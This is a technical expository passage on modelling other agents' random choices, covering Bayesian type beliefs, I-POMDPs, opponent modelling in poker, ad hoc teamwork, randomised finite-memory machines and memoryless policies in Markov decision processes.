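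In the extreme case, two types are outcome-equivalent. Both give any particular history the same probability whatever HBA does, so the ratio of HBA's beliefs in them never changes. A modeller who includes both a persistent program and its external counterpart will never find out which is running, but this doesn't affect predictions or plans.

Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA on 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, and gave it ten types, including the true one. HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under twenty. In some games the prior still affected payoffs long afterwards, because it influenced HBA's first actions, which influenced how the other player behaved.

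### Types that change during play

The product posterior assumes that each player keeps the same type throughout, and it can break down if the game redraws the types at every step. In an example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, player 2 has the types "always A" and "always B", and the game picks one with equal probability before each move. The first A reduces the belief in "always B" to zero, and the first B does the same to "always A". Once both actions have occurred, which happens by the fifth move with probability 15/16, every type has weight zero and the posterior is 0/0.

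With persistent draws, the modeller wrongly assumed that the program redrew at each step. Using the product rule here is the opposite error, because it treats a renewed draw as persistent.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's sum posterior avoids the collapse by adding the action probabilities along the history instead of multiplying them. In the example, the sums count the A's and B's, so the beliefs approach the correct value of 1/2 each. The sum posterior also works with single calls to a program with fresh draws, because one zero cannot eliminate a type and the random errors average out over time.

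But the sum posterior can be wrong when types randomise. In another of their examples, player 2's type is always "always A", and the alternative type plays A and B with equal probability. After t moves, all of them A, the sums are t and t/2, so the beliefs stay at 2/3 and 1/3, although they should be 1 and 0. HBA therefore always assigns B probability 1/6. The product posterior converges to the correct beliefs, because the alternative type's weight halves with every A.

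Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution if two averages tend to zero. The average overlap measures how much probability different types give to the same observed actions, and the average stochasticity measures how random the types' choices are. In the "always A" example, the average overlap is 0.75 and the average stochasticity is 0.5. Both can be high early on, as with learning agents that explore at first and then stop. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend choosing types with little overlap, since very similar types are redundant. If the types of several players are correlated, another version of the posterior is needed.

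Sometimes the modeller can satisfy these conditions by moving the randomness out of the types. In the "always A" example, the modeller could replace the coin-tossing type with "always B". The type of a player who tosses coins then changes at random between "always A" and "always B", and the sum posterior correctly gives probability 1 to "always A" for a player who only plays A.

### What an observer with a partial view can infer

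Beliefs over types only show how the types compare with each other, so one type can end up with a probability close to 1 even if every hypothesised type is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, therefore test a single hypothesis about an agent by comparing its real actions with actions sampled from the hypothesis. They allow the agent to have information that the observer lacks, such as its own payoffs, but assume that this information is a deterministic function of the observer's history. Without this assumption, the hypothesised behaviour would itself be a random variable, a case they leave out.

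To handle that case, let H be the complete history, including everything the agent has privately observed, and let h be what the observer has seen. As before, W(H | z) collects the agent's probabilities for its own actions and O(H) all the others, which now include those of the agent's observations. Let D(h | H) be the probability that the observer sees h when the complete history is H. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief about the agent's draw and the complete history is

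b(z, H | h) = λ(z) W(H | z) O(H) D(h | H) / P(h),

where P(h) is the sum of λ(z′) W(H′ | z′) O(H′) D(h | H′) over all draws z′ and complete histories H′. The observer's probability that the agent takes action a next is

Σ b(z, H | h) π(H, a | z),

summed over all z and H.

Under a full view, only H = h is possible, so O(H) cancels. Under a partial view, several complete histories may fit what the observer has seen, each with its own O and D. The probabilities of state changes, sensor readings and other agents' actions then remain in the formula. The observer's own action probabilities still cancel, because they depend only on h.

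The result is a distribution over the agent's actions for each observed history that depends on both the type and its environment. If the environment changes, so does the distribution, even if the agent's program stays the same.

Summing the formula over z replaces λ(z)W(H | z) with W(H), which is the same for a program and its external counterpart. An observer whose sensors respond only to states and actions can therefore use the external counterpart without error, provided that the counterpart is defined on the agent's history, not the observer's.

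#### A hidden card

Suppose an agent is dealt one card, which is high with probability 0.5, and keeps it for two rounds. In each round it bets exactly when the card is high, so its rule is deterministic. An observer who cannot see the card expects a bet in the first round with probability 0.5. The agent's first action reveals whether the card is high, so the observer then expects a bet in the second round with probability 1 if the agent bet in the first and 0 if it did not. If only a fifth of the cards in the deck were high, the observer's first-round probability would be 0.2, although the agent's rule would be the same.

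To the observer, this agent seems to toss a coin once before play and stick to the result. If the dealer gave it a new card each round, it would seem to toss a coin every round.

To predict the agent, the observer may also need to know other agents' strategies. Suppose that a third player has seen the card and acts before the agent, raising with probability 0.9 if the card is low and 0.1 if it is high. With the even deck, a raise lowers the observer's probability that the agent will bet from 0.5 to 0.1. If the third player raised half the time regardless of the card, the probability would stay at 0.5.

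#### An unreliable sensor

An agent tosses a fair coin once to choose left or right and then moves to that side in every round. The observer cannot see the moves but gets a sensor reading each round, with independent errors. The table gives the observer's probability that the next move is left.

| Readings so far | Perfect sensor | Sensor right 80% of the time | Sensor right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
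| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Left, right | Cannot occur | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each reading of "left" multiplies the odds that the agent is going left by 4 with the better sensor and by 1.5 with the worse one, and each reading of "right" divides them by the same number. To be 99 per cent sure that the agent is going left, the observer needs four more readings of "left" than of "right" with the better sensor, and twelve more with the worse one.

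To update its belief in the types "always left" and "always right" correctly, the observer multiplies the probability of each type by the probability of the sensor's reading given that type's move. A wrong reading then weakens the belief in the true type but does not eliminate it. If the observer instead treated the readings as moves and applied the product rule, it would rule out both types as soon as the sensor had shown each side once.

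### When a private signal is as good as a coin

An agent's private signal can replace an internal random draw if the signal is independent of everything else that matters in the game. Its probability then separates from the other factors in O(H) and has the same role as λ(z). A signal that lasts the whole game acts as a persistent draw, and a new signal each round acts as a fresh draw.

The card does not meet this condition, because it also affects the payoffs. Suppose an opponent who calls a bet wins 1 against a low card and loses 1 against a high one. With the even deck, calling an agent that bets on a coin toss breaks even on average, while calling the agent that bets only on high cards always loses 1. The two agents are therefore not outcome-equivalent, even though both bet half the time.

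The signal must also have enough possible values. A card that is high or low with equal probability lets the agent bet with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not 1/3. A signal with a continuous distribution lets it bet with any probability. *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* proves that a game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium in deterministic strategies if each player observes a private signal of this kind, independent of the other players' observations and payoffs.

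In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) used private information to explain why players would use mixed strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the actions she mixes, so she has no obvious reason to choose them with exactly the equilibrium probabilities. Harsanyi proposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows. Each player then has a definite best action but appears to the others to randomise.

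For example, two drivers meet at a junction, and each can go or yield. Yielding is worth 0, going is worth 1 if the other driver yields, and going costs 3 if the other also goes. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/4. Now let each driver have a private extra gain from going, drawn uniformly between −A and A, to represent how much of a hurry she is in. Each driver goes exactly when her gain exceeds a threshold, and the equilibrium probability of going is

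(A + 1) / (2A + 4).

This is about 0.262 when A = 0.1 and 0.251 when A = 0.01, and it approaches 1/4 as the disturbance shrinks. Neither driver randomises deliberately, but each looks to the other like a driver who does.

*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that under fairly weak conditions on the information in a game, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a deterministic one that hardly changes anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the others use. Fu (2008), in *Mixed-strategy equilibria and strong purification for games with private and public information*, finds that exact replacement is possible in games with finitely many actions where players have both kinds of information, provided that the private information is diffuse (no single value has positive probability) and independent across players given the public information.

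### Beliefs about what the other agent has seen

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of a single agent that plans with incomplete information about the state of the world. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends it to several agents with the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which the planning agent holds beliefs about the state and about models of the other agent. Each model consists of the other agent's private history, a function from private histories to distributions over actions, and a description of how that agent's observations arise. It is therefore a type with external randomisation, defined on what the other agent has seen.

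In the simplest case, the updated belief in a state s′ and a private history g′ of the other agent is proportional to

Σ b(s, g) f(g, a) T(s, a, s′) E₁(s′, a, o₁) E₂(s′, a, o₂).

The sum runs over the previous states s and the other agent's possible actions a. Here f gives the other agent's action probabilities, T the state transition probabilities, and E₁ and E₂ the probabilities of the planner's observation o₁ and the other agent's observation o₂. The new private history g′ is g with o₂ added. The planner's own action is known, so the notation omits it. As expected from the general formula, none of these factors cancels.

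The other agent may be a simple machine or a rational planner with its own beliefs. A rational planner may also have beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on. Computing infinitely nested beliefs is in general impossible, so planners stop at a finite level. If they consider at most M models at each of l levels, the work is equivalent to solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs.

The framework's main example is a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other and −1 for listening. A listening agent hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. It may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door, which matters because the tiger then moves behind a random door.

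Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, the planner knows that the other agent doesn't know, and both listen. If the planner hears a growl on the left and no creak, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 that the other agent also heard a growl on the left. If the planner instead starts without knowing what the other agent believes, then after one growl and with two moves left, it still assigns probability 0.97 to the other agent listening again. A simpler model that treats the other agent as constant noise keeps this probability at 0.8, and planning with it yields less reward.

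In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation needed for the belief update by tracking a sample of possible states and models at each level of nesting. This does not reduce the number of possible policies a planner has to consider.

### Poker hands that nobody shows

In poker, a player sees the opponent's cards only if the hand reaches a showdown. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) models an opponent as an unknown behaviour strategy β and updates beliefs about it after every hand. At a showdown, the likelihood of β is proportional to the product of the probabilities it assigns to the opponent's actions, given the revealed cards. If somebody folds, the cards stay hidden, and the likelihood is the sum of these products over all the cards the opponent could have held.

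When the opponent's card stays hidden, the modeller has to multiply the probabilities of the opponent's actions in the hand for each possible card, then sum over the cards, weighting each by its probability. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, always bets with a high card, and bets a third of the time with a low one. If the opponent bets twice and the modeller then folds without seeing the card, the likelihood of the two bets is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 5/9. Squaring the average betting rate of 2/3 gives only 4/9, the same kind of error as with the persistent explorer.

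The shuffling probabilities drop out of Southey and colleagues' formula because every specific hand is equally likely. The deck still affects the result, since a deck with more high cards adds more terms to the sum. The modeller's own strategy also drops out because it depends only on cards and actions that the modeller knows.

They tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, by sampling 1,000 opponent strategies from a prior and updating their probabilities during matches of 200 hands. Against opponents drawn from the same prior, the most favourable test, the Bayesian players did better than Vexbot, a leading opponent-modelling program that relied on observed frequencies. Against an equilibrium strategy, they lost slightly less than Vexbot, and they usually assigned most of the probability to one sampled strategy within 20 hands.

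Vexbot could form beliefs that matched no possible behaviour strategy, for example that the opponent could always show a winning hand. It would then fold so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected them.

Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁸ states, so a player will almost never meet the same information set twice, and learning about each one separately doesn't help. Southey and colleagues used an expert's prior that describes whole strategies with ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs. Over 200 hands, a player using this prior did about as well as Vexbot, and slightly better towards the end. They assume that the opponent's strategy never changes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

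### Partners out of sight

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes Bayesian updating over a list of possible partner types as the traditional approach. Much of the earlier work assumed the agent could see the state and its partners' actions.

*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho et al., 2023) drops both assumptions. Its method, ATPO, keeps a list of candidate models. Each model combines a task with a way for the teammates to behave, so it describes partner and environment together, as the general formula requires. The model's state transitions already average over the teammates' action probabilities, so the agent never has to identify individual actions. For each model, the agent tracks a belief about the state, calculates how likely its latest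 observation was under that model, and uses the result to update the model's probability.

In these models, teammates choose their actions based only on the current state, so representing a teammate that makes a lasting random choice would require a separate model for each possible outcome.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO on 70 POMDPs in 11 domains, including navigation, hunting prey and cooking. On average, the correct model was the most probable after five steps, and its probability reached about 70 per cent after ten steps and 90 per cent after twenty. In an open grid world, ATPO scored 86.5 on average, compared with 93.4 for an agent that had the same partial view but knew the task and the teammate, and 39.9 for one that picked a candidate model at random at each step. In three domains, picking at random did as well as ATPO or slightly better. In two of these, nearly any candidate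 model led to good play. In the third, a cooking game, scores varied widely between trials.

Listing all possible partners becomes impractical when their behaviour varies widely. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train an agent with partners generated by a neural network. The network draws a hidden variable z, which represents a style of play, and the simulated partner chooses its actions with probabilities that depend on z and its own history. The partner's behaviour therefore combines a persistent draw of z with external randomisation over actions.

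A partial view makes these styles harder to learn, because different behaviours can look the same when the partner is out of sight. Yang and colleagues therefore first train one network on the combined views of both agents, then train a second to match it using only one agent's view. Their agent, PIP, also learns to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. Training can compare these estimates with records of what the partner did, but afterwards PIP relies only on its own observations.

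Yang and colleagues compared PIP with six other methods in a cooking game where each agent saw only a 7 × 7 window around itself. They used four kitchen layouts and 12 partners that PIP had not met in training. PIP scored 249 in an open kitchen, against 165.5 for the next best method, and 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, against 77.3. On the layout that forced the players to cooperate, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error. In the open kitchen, the improved partner generator alone raised the baseline score from 163.3 to 181.6, the estimates of the partner's position and behaviour alone raised it to 183.1, and the two together raised it to 249.

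PIP's estimates helped most with partners who were out of view most often. In a study with 66 people, participants scored higher with PIP than with two other agents and most often ranked it easiest to work with.

*NestRL* (2026) replaces the I-POMDP's belief update, which takes too much computation to perform exactly, with a learned summary of the interaction. The agent trains with a finite set of fixed partners whose types it cannot see, and learns to represent what it can infer about them from their past behaviour. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers teams in which the number of unfamiliar partners can also vary, and defines each agent's policy as a function from its own observations and actions to a distribution over actions.

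A learned summary of this kind can be accurate only in environments like those it was trained in, because the link between what an observer sees and what a partner will do depends on the environment. Yang and colleagues train their partner generator and agent separately for each kitchen layout, so their results do not show how well PIP's estimates would carry over to a new one.

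## When the policy has limited memory

Both conversions assume that a strategy can depend on the whole history. The external counterpart of a persistent draw requires the probability of each draw given everything the agent has done, and the equivalent mixture requires deterministic strategies that specify an action for every history. Randour (2025) points out in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that the equivalence relies on infinite memory and on distributions over infinitely many strategies, which may be unrealistic for software that controls a real system.

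Limited memory matters even for an agent that sees every state and action. After n A's in a row, the external counterpart of the persistent ε-greedy agent plays B with probability 1/(2(1 + 4 × 2ⁿ)), which is 1/10, 1/18 and 1/34 for n = 0, 1 and 2. This probability changes with every further A, so the program needs unbounded memory to count the A's.

### Three places for chance in a machine

A finite-memory strategy is a machine with finitely many memory states. It has a start state, an output rule that picks an action based on the memory state and the current state of the game, and an update rule that picks the next memory state after each round. Any of the three may be random. Main and Randour label each kind of machine with three letters, for the start, the outputs and the updates, where each letter is D for deterministic or R for random.

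A machine that randomises only its initial memory state (RDD) picks one of finitely many deterministic machines and follows it to the end, so it is a mixture over a limited number of deterministic strategies with limited memory. A machine that randomises only its outputs (DRD) is a stochastic policy with external randomisation, because the history determines its memory state and each memory state has fixed action probabilities.

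*How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) gives an example of each pattern from everyday software. One internet protocol draws a random address for a device only once, at the start, so the paper describes it as a mixed strategy. The secure shell protocol, which encrypts remote logins, draws a new random key every hour or every gigabyte, so it also needs randomness during play.

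Main and Randour compare all eight classes of machine by outcome-equivalence. One class includes another if every machine in the second has an outcome-equivalent machine in the first.

| What is random | Code | Classes it can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | DDD | Only itself |
| Start | RDD | DDD |
| Outputs | DRD | RDD and DDD |
| Start and outputs | RRD | DRD, RDD and DDD |
| Updates | DDR | DDD, but not RDD, DRD or RRD |
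| Updates, together with the start, the outputs or both | RDR, DRR, RRR | All of them |

None of the machines in the first four rows can imitate every DDR machine. The classes differ even in a game with one player, one state and two actions. The inclusions hold for any number of players, including players who cannot see the state, as long as they see their own actions. If players cannot see their own actions, random outputs are no longer enough to imitate a random start.

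Kuhn's theorem therefore survives in only one direction. Random outputs can imitate a random start, but a random start cannot imitate random outputs.

### The cost of postponing a draw

To imitate a random start state, a machine with random outputs has to track which start states still fit the history, and this can take far more memory than the original machine uses.

Main and Randour prove this with a game that works like a guessing game. A player draws a secret number from 1 to k, each equally likely. The opponent can ask whether it is a particular number, as often as he likes, and the player answers truthfully. The opponent can also ask for the number itself, and the player then keeps naming it until the game ends. A machine that draws the number at the start needs k memory states, one for each number.

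A machine with random outputs cannot draw the number in advance, so it says "yes" to the first question with probability 1/k. If it has said "no" to three different numbers, it says "yes" to a fourth with probability 1/(k − 3). When the opponent asks for the number, it picks one at random from those it has not ruled out. The opponent's questions can leave any non-empty set of numbers, and each set requires different odds for this last answer, so the machine needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 memory states. This bound is 7 for k = 3 and 1,048,575 for k = 20, and it also holds if chance picks the questions.

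Counting memory states can make a strategy look harder to implement than it is. A programmer can record which of 20 numbers are still possible in 20 bits, while storing the secret number takes five. Randour makes a similar point about a strategy that must go round a loop N times before doing something else, which needs N + 1 memory states as a machine but only a counter as a program. The exponential growth is a serious obstacle for an algorithm that has to list or search the memory states, but a smaller one for a program that only has to play the strategy.

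### Why a random start cannot imitate a coin

A machine with one memory state and random outputs can toss a fair coin forever, which no finite mixture of deterministic strategies can reproduce. If a deterministic machine with n memory states plays alone in a game with one state, it must repeat a memory state within n rounds, after which its actions cycle.

This affects what a player can guarantee. Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b* in every round, at the same time, and the first player wins as soon as the choices match. If she tosses a fair coin each time, she wins with probability 1, because each round gives a match with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. If she instead picks one of k deterministic machines at random at the start, the opponent can always play the opposite of what the most likely machine would play. She is using that machine with probability at least 1/k,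 and then the choices never match.

The player can make this loss small. If she draws her first ten choices in advance, with all 1,024 sequences equally likely, the opponent has a 1/1,024 chance of avoiding a match in those rounds. With a large enough mixture, she can bring her probability of winning as close to 1 as she likes, but she can't reach 1.

### A fair coin or always b

Random outputs alone have a limit too. Consider a machine that starts in one of two memory states with equal probability and stays there. In one state it tosses a fair coin between *a* and *b* in every round, and in the other it always plays *b*.

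After k rounds of *b*, the coin-tossing state has weight 1/2 × 1/2ᵏ and the other state has weight 1/2. The machine is therefore tossing coins with probability 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), and its next action is *a* with half that probability:

1/(2(1 + 2ᵏ)).

This gives 1/4 at the start, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. After a single *a*, the machine must be tossing coins, so the probability is 1/2 from then on.

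No finite machine with random outputs alone can do this. Its history determines its memory state, and each memory state has only one probability of *a* in this game, so a machine with n memory states can use at most n different probabilities, while the original uses infinitely many. The persistent ε-greedy agent has the same problem, since it is the same machine with the letters exchanged and different starting odds. Its starting odds of 4 to 1 are those the coin-or-*b* machine reaches after two *b*'s.

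A finite machine can approximate the original by using the correct probabilities for the first ten rounds of *b* and then, if no *a* has occurred, playing *b* forever. This takes twelve memory states: ten to count, one for the coin and one for *b* forever. The two machines behave differently only if the original would have played its first *a* after ten *b*'s, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2¹⁰ = 1/2,048.

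The remaining difference can matter to an opponent. Cristau and colleagues illustrate this with the snowball game. One player is hiding and may run in any round, while the other has a single snowball and may throw it in any round. The thrower wins if she throws in the same round that he runs, or if he hides forever and she never throws. Otherwise the runner wins.

Suppose the thrower uses a finite machine with random outputs only, and the runner knows it. As long as he hides and she holds the snowball, he can work out the probability that she throws in each round. If that probability is zero in some round, he hides until then, runs, and wins for certain, because any earlier throw was wasted. If the probability is never zero, it stays above some fixed positive number, because the machine has only finitely many probabilities. If he keeps hiding, she will then eventually waste the snowball with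 probability 1.

The coin-or-*b* machine does better, with *a* as "throw" and *b* as "hold". If the runner hides forever, the thrower wins with probability 1/2. If he runs in round n, she wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, because the machine must be tossing coins, hold the ball for the first n − 1 rounds and throw in round n. So she has a positive chance of winning against every strategy, but if he runs in round 20, that chance is less than one in two million.

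Cristau and colleagues study finite games in which both players move at the same time and one must avoid certain states. They prove that in every such game, wherever this player can have a positive chance of success, two memory states are enough to achieve one. Their machine picks a new memory state by coin toss each time the game moves to a different level of danger. Main and Randour show that a random initial memory state and random outputs also suffice. Their machine makes all these coin tosses at the start, one for each level where it may need one, so with r such levels it has 2ʳ memory states.

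### What random updates add

Making every random draw at the start doesn't always work, because a game may need an unlimited number of draws. Suppose the coin-or-*b* machine plays *b* once and then draws whether to toss coins or always play *b*. Whenever it plays *a*, it starts over. This machine has three memory states, and Main and Randour prove that no finite machine with deterministic updates can imitate it, even one whose starting state and outputs are random.

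The proof works by counting the memory states that are still possible given the history. With deterministic updates, each memory state has only one successor, so this number can never grow. After every *a*, the imitating machine must have a positive probability of never playing *a* again. After a long enough run of *b*'s, at least one of the possible memory states must therefore be unable to play *a*. If the machine then plays *a*, that state is no longer possible. The original machine can repeat this pattern any number of times with positive probability, but the imitating machine loses at least one possible state each time and eventually has none left.

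Random updates alone cannot produce a random first action. They can do everything a finite machine can do when combined with either a random start or random outputs.

If a machine's outputs and updates are random, replacing its random start with a fixed one requires only one additional memory state. From this state, the new machine chooses its first action using the original's action probabilities, averaged over the original's possible starting states. Its first update then draws a memory state with the probabilities that the original would have after that action.

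If the machine's initial memory state and its memory updates are random, its outputs can be deterministic, because it can choose its next action when it draws its next memory state. For example, to choose between *a* and *b* by coin toss in every round, it needs two memory states, "*a* next" and "*b* next", and draws a new one after each round.

In a game with several states, the next state is not known in advance, so the machine draws a plan with an action for each state. Suppose there are three states, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in the first, among three actions with equal probability in the second, and among three actions with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in the third. Drawing the actions independently gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible plans. If the machine instead uses the same random number between 0 and 1 for all three states, as in Aumann's method,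 the plan changes only at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so four plans are enough. In general, a machine with n memory states in a game with S states and A actions needs at most n(S(A − 1) + 1) memory states after this change.

Some tasks cannot be done exactly without random updates. Main and Randour discuss a game in which a player must reach each of three targets with probability at least 1/3, whatever the opponent does. At one point in a loop, her probability of going right must start at 2/3 and halve with every lap. A machine with three memory states can do this by switching, with probability 1/2 on each lap, from sometimes going right to always going left. No machine with deterministic updates can do this, but random outputs alone can bring the probability of reaching each target within any chosen margin of 1/3.

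*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026), for example, uses a version of this classification for machines with a fixed start.

### When only expected payoffs matter

Many goals require much less than outcome-equivalence. Most results about such goals concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which a single agent sees the state and the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

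Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, study agents with several payoffs. They prove that if there are d payoffs and their expected values are finite under every strategy, an agent can match any combination of expected payoffs that some strategy achieves by mixing at most d + 1 deterministic strategies. If some expected values are infinite but well defined, such mixtures can approximate any of these combinations.

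Their example is a commuter who wants a high probability of arriving within 40 minutes and a short average journey. A strike often delays the train, while the bicycle is reliable. No deterministic strategy gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes more than 90 per cent of the time with an average journey of under 27 minutes. The commuter can meet both goals by choosing at random, before leaving home, between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle".

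For many common payoffs, mixing deterministic finite-memory machines is enough to achieve every attainable combination of expected payoffs. A machine with a random start can do this mixing. Machines of this kind are the weakest random machines, apart from DDR machines, which are not comparable with them. The repeated coin still has no equivalent among machines with a random start, but this does not affect which expected payoffs they can achieve.

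### Policies with no memory

A memoryless policy is a machine with one memory state, so its action probabilities depend only on the current state of the game. Such policies are the standard choice in reinforcement learning. When the goal is to maximise a single expected discounted reward in a finite MDP, at least one of the best memoryless policies is deterministic.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds in an environment with one state, and earns 1 for each *a* and nothing for each *b*. A mixture that follows "always a" or "always b" with equal probability earns 50 on average, as does a policy that tosses a fair coin in every round. But the mixture always earns either 0 or 100, so its standard deviation is 50, compared with 5 for the coin-tossing policy.

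Which is better depends on the goal. If the agent needs at least 40, the coin succeeds about 98 per cent of the time and the mixture half the time. If it needs at least 60, the coin succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and the mixture still half the time.

No memoryless policy reproduces the mixture, but one additional bit of memory is enough to record the first action and reproduce it. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved a general version for finite MDPs. If an agent draws a deterministic memoryless policy at random at the start, some single policy that may use the history gives the whole process the same probabilities.

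The coin and the mixture agree only on the probability of each action in each round. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) showed that for any policy in a finite MDP, however much it remembers, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and time step and has the same probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step.

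In state s at time t, the Markov policy chooses each action with the probability that the original policy chooses it, given only that the process is in s at time t. The proof is by induction on t. If the two policies agree on the probabilities of all state-action pairs at one step, they agree on the probabilities of the states at the next, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. By construction, they then also agree on the probabilities of the state-action pairs at that step.

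This construction averages over the agent's draws, as the external counterpart does, but it ignores how the agent reached the state, and its weights can depend on the environment. Suppose the agent again follows "always *a*" or "always *b*" with equal probability. If *a* leads to a certain room with probability 0.9 and *b* leads there with probability 0.1, an agent in that room is following "always *a*" with probability 0.9, so the new policy plays *a* there with that probability. If both actions led to the room equally often, the new policy would play *a* there with probability 1/2. The external counterpart would not change, because it conditions on which action the agent took. So the new policy matches the original only in the environment it was calculated for.

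### Dropping the clock

Derman and Strauch's policies depend only on the current state and time step. With discounting, the policy doesn't need the time step. The occupancy of a state-action pair is its expected number of occurrences, with an occurrence at step t weighted by γᵗ. Dividing a pair's occupancy by the total occupancy of its state gives a probability for each action, and the memoryless policy with these probabilities has the same occupancies as the original policy.

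Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with an agent that chooses between continuing and stopping. Suppose it always continues twice and then stops, and γ = 0.9. The occupancy of "continue" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and that of "stop" is 0.81, so the memoryless policy stops with probability 0.81/2.71, or about 0.30, at every step. Both policies have the same expected discounted reward, whatever the rewards for the two actions. But the original always takes exactly three actions, while the memoryless policy takes only one about 30 per cent of the time and sometimes takes ten or more. The memoryless policy also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, it would stop with probability 1/7.

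Laroche and colleagues knew of no formal proof of this result and gave one that also covers infinite state spaces and many problems without discounting. But there were earlier proofs for the discounted case, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites several, including work by Vivek Borkar from 1988.

Without discounting, an agent that cares about long-run averages may need to know which round it is in. Suppose it starts in the first of two rooms and in each round either stays or moves to the other room. It can toss a coin in the first round to decide whether to move, and then stay where it is forever. On average, it spends half its time in each room in the long run, and its long-run frequency of moving is zero.

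A memoryless policy without a clock cannot achieve this. If it has some chance of leaving each room, the agent keeps moving between them forever. If it never leaves the first room, the agent spends all its time there, and if it leaves the first but never the second, the agent ends up permanently in the second. Derman and Strauch report that this problem does not arise if every deterministic memoryless policy leads to only one group of states that the process keeps revisiting. In the two rooms, "always stay" leads to two such groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, called unichain, under which the long-run frequencies also do not depend on where the agent starts.

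### Which goals the frequencies cover

If a goal depends only on the expected state-action frequencies, an agent that knows only the current state and time step can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. Such goals include maximising expected total, discounted or long-run average reward, and keeping expected costs within limits. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), for example, uses the step-by-step result to analyse algorithms whose recommendations people may not follow.

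Goals that concern the whole course of play are different. The table compares the mixture of "always a" and "always b" with the fair coin in the 100-round example.

| Goal | Do the frequencies determine it? | Mixture | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost, if each *a* costs 2 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the total | No | 2,500 | 25 |
| Probability of earning at least 60 | No | 50% | About 3% |
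| Probability of playing both actions | No | 0 | Almost 100% |

Sometimes the designer can fix the problem by adding the missing information to the state. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) adds the reward earned so far, for agents that care about the variance of their total reward. In the 100-round example, a policy that depends on the reward so far and the round number can reproduce the mixture exactly. The agent tosses a coin in the first round, and afterwards plays *a* if it has earned anything and *b* if it has not.

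Randomness can also replace memory. If an agent must play both *a* and *b* infinitely often, a deterministic strategy needs one bit of memory to alternate between them. A memoryless policy that flips a coin at every step succeeds with probability 1, while a mixture that picks "always *a*" or "always *b*" at the start never does. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that randomisation also makes memoryless strategies more powerful when the goal concerns entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

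Reinforcement learning programs often train on stored data from many earlier versions of a policy. Laroche and colleagues show that if each version has no memory of earlier episodes, one memoryless policy has the same occupancies as all of them together. Guarantees for data from a memoryless policy can therefore extend to this stored data if the learning method uses individual steps. Methods that learn from whole trajectories, such as Decision Transformers, which predict actions from the total reward that followed, cannot make full use of this result. They learn something different from an equal mix of "always a" and "always b" episodes than from episodes where a coin toss chooses each action, even though both contain the same number of *a*'s on average.

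## When random draws are shared between agents or can be read by others

Even with unlimited memory, an agent's internal randomisation has an external equivalent only if the other agents' random choices are independent of its draws and those agents react only to the history. Two trading programs that start from the same random seed violate the first condition, and an opponent who reacts to what it sees inside the agent's program violates the second.

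### Two agents with one coin

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give an example with three players, in which HBA controls player 1. Players 2 and 3 each have two possible types, "always A" and "always B". Before every round, a fair coin toss decides which of them is "always A" and which is "always B", so they never choose the same action.

Each player's actions, observed alone, look like fair coin flips, and its external counterpart plays A with probability 1/2 after every history. If the two counterparts randomise independently, they choose the same action half the time, whereas the original players never do.

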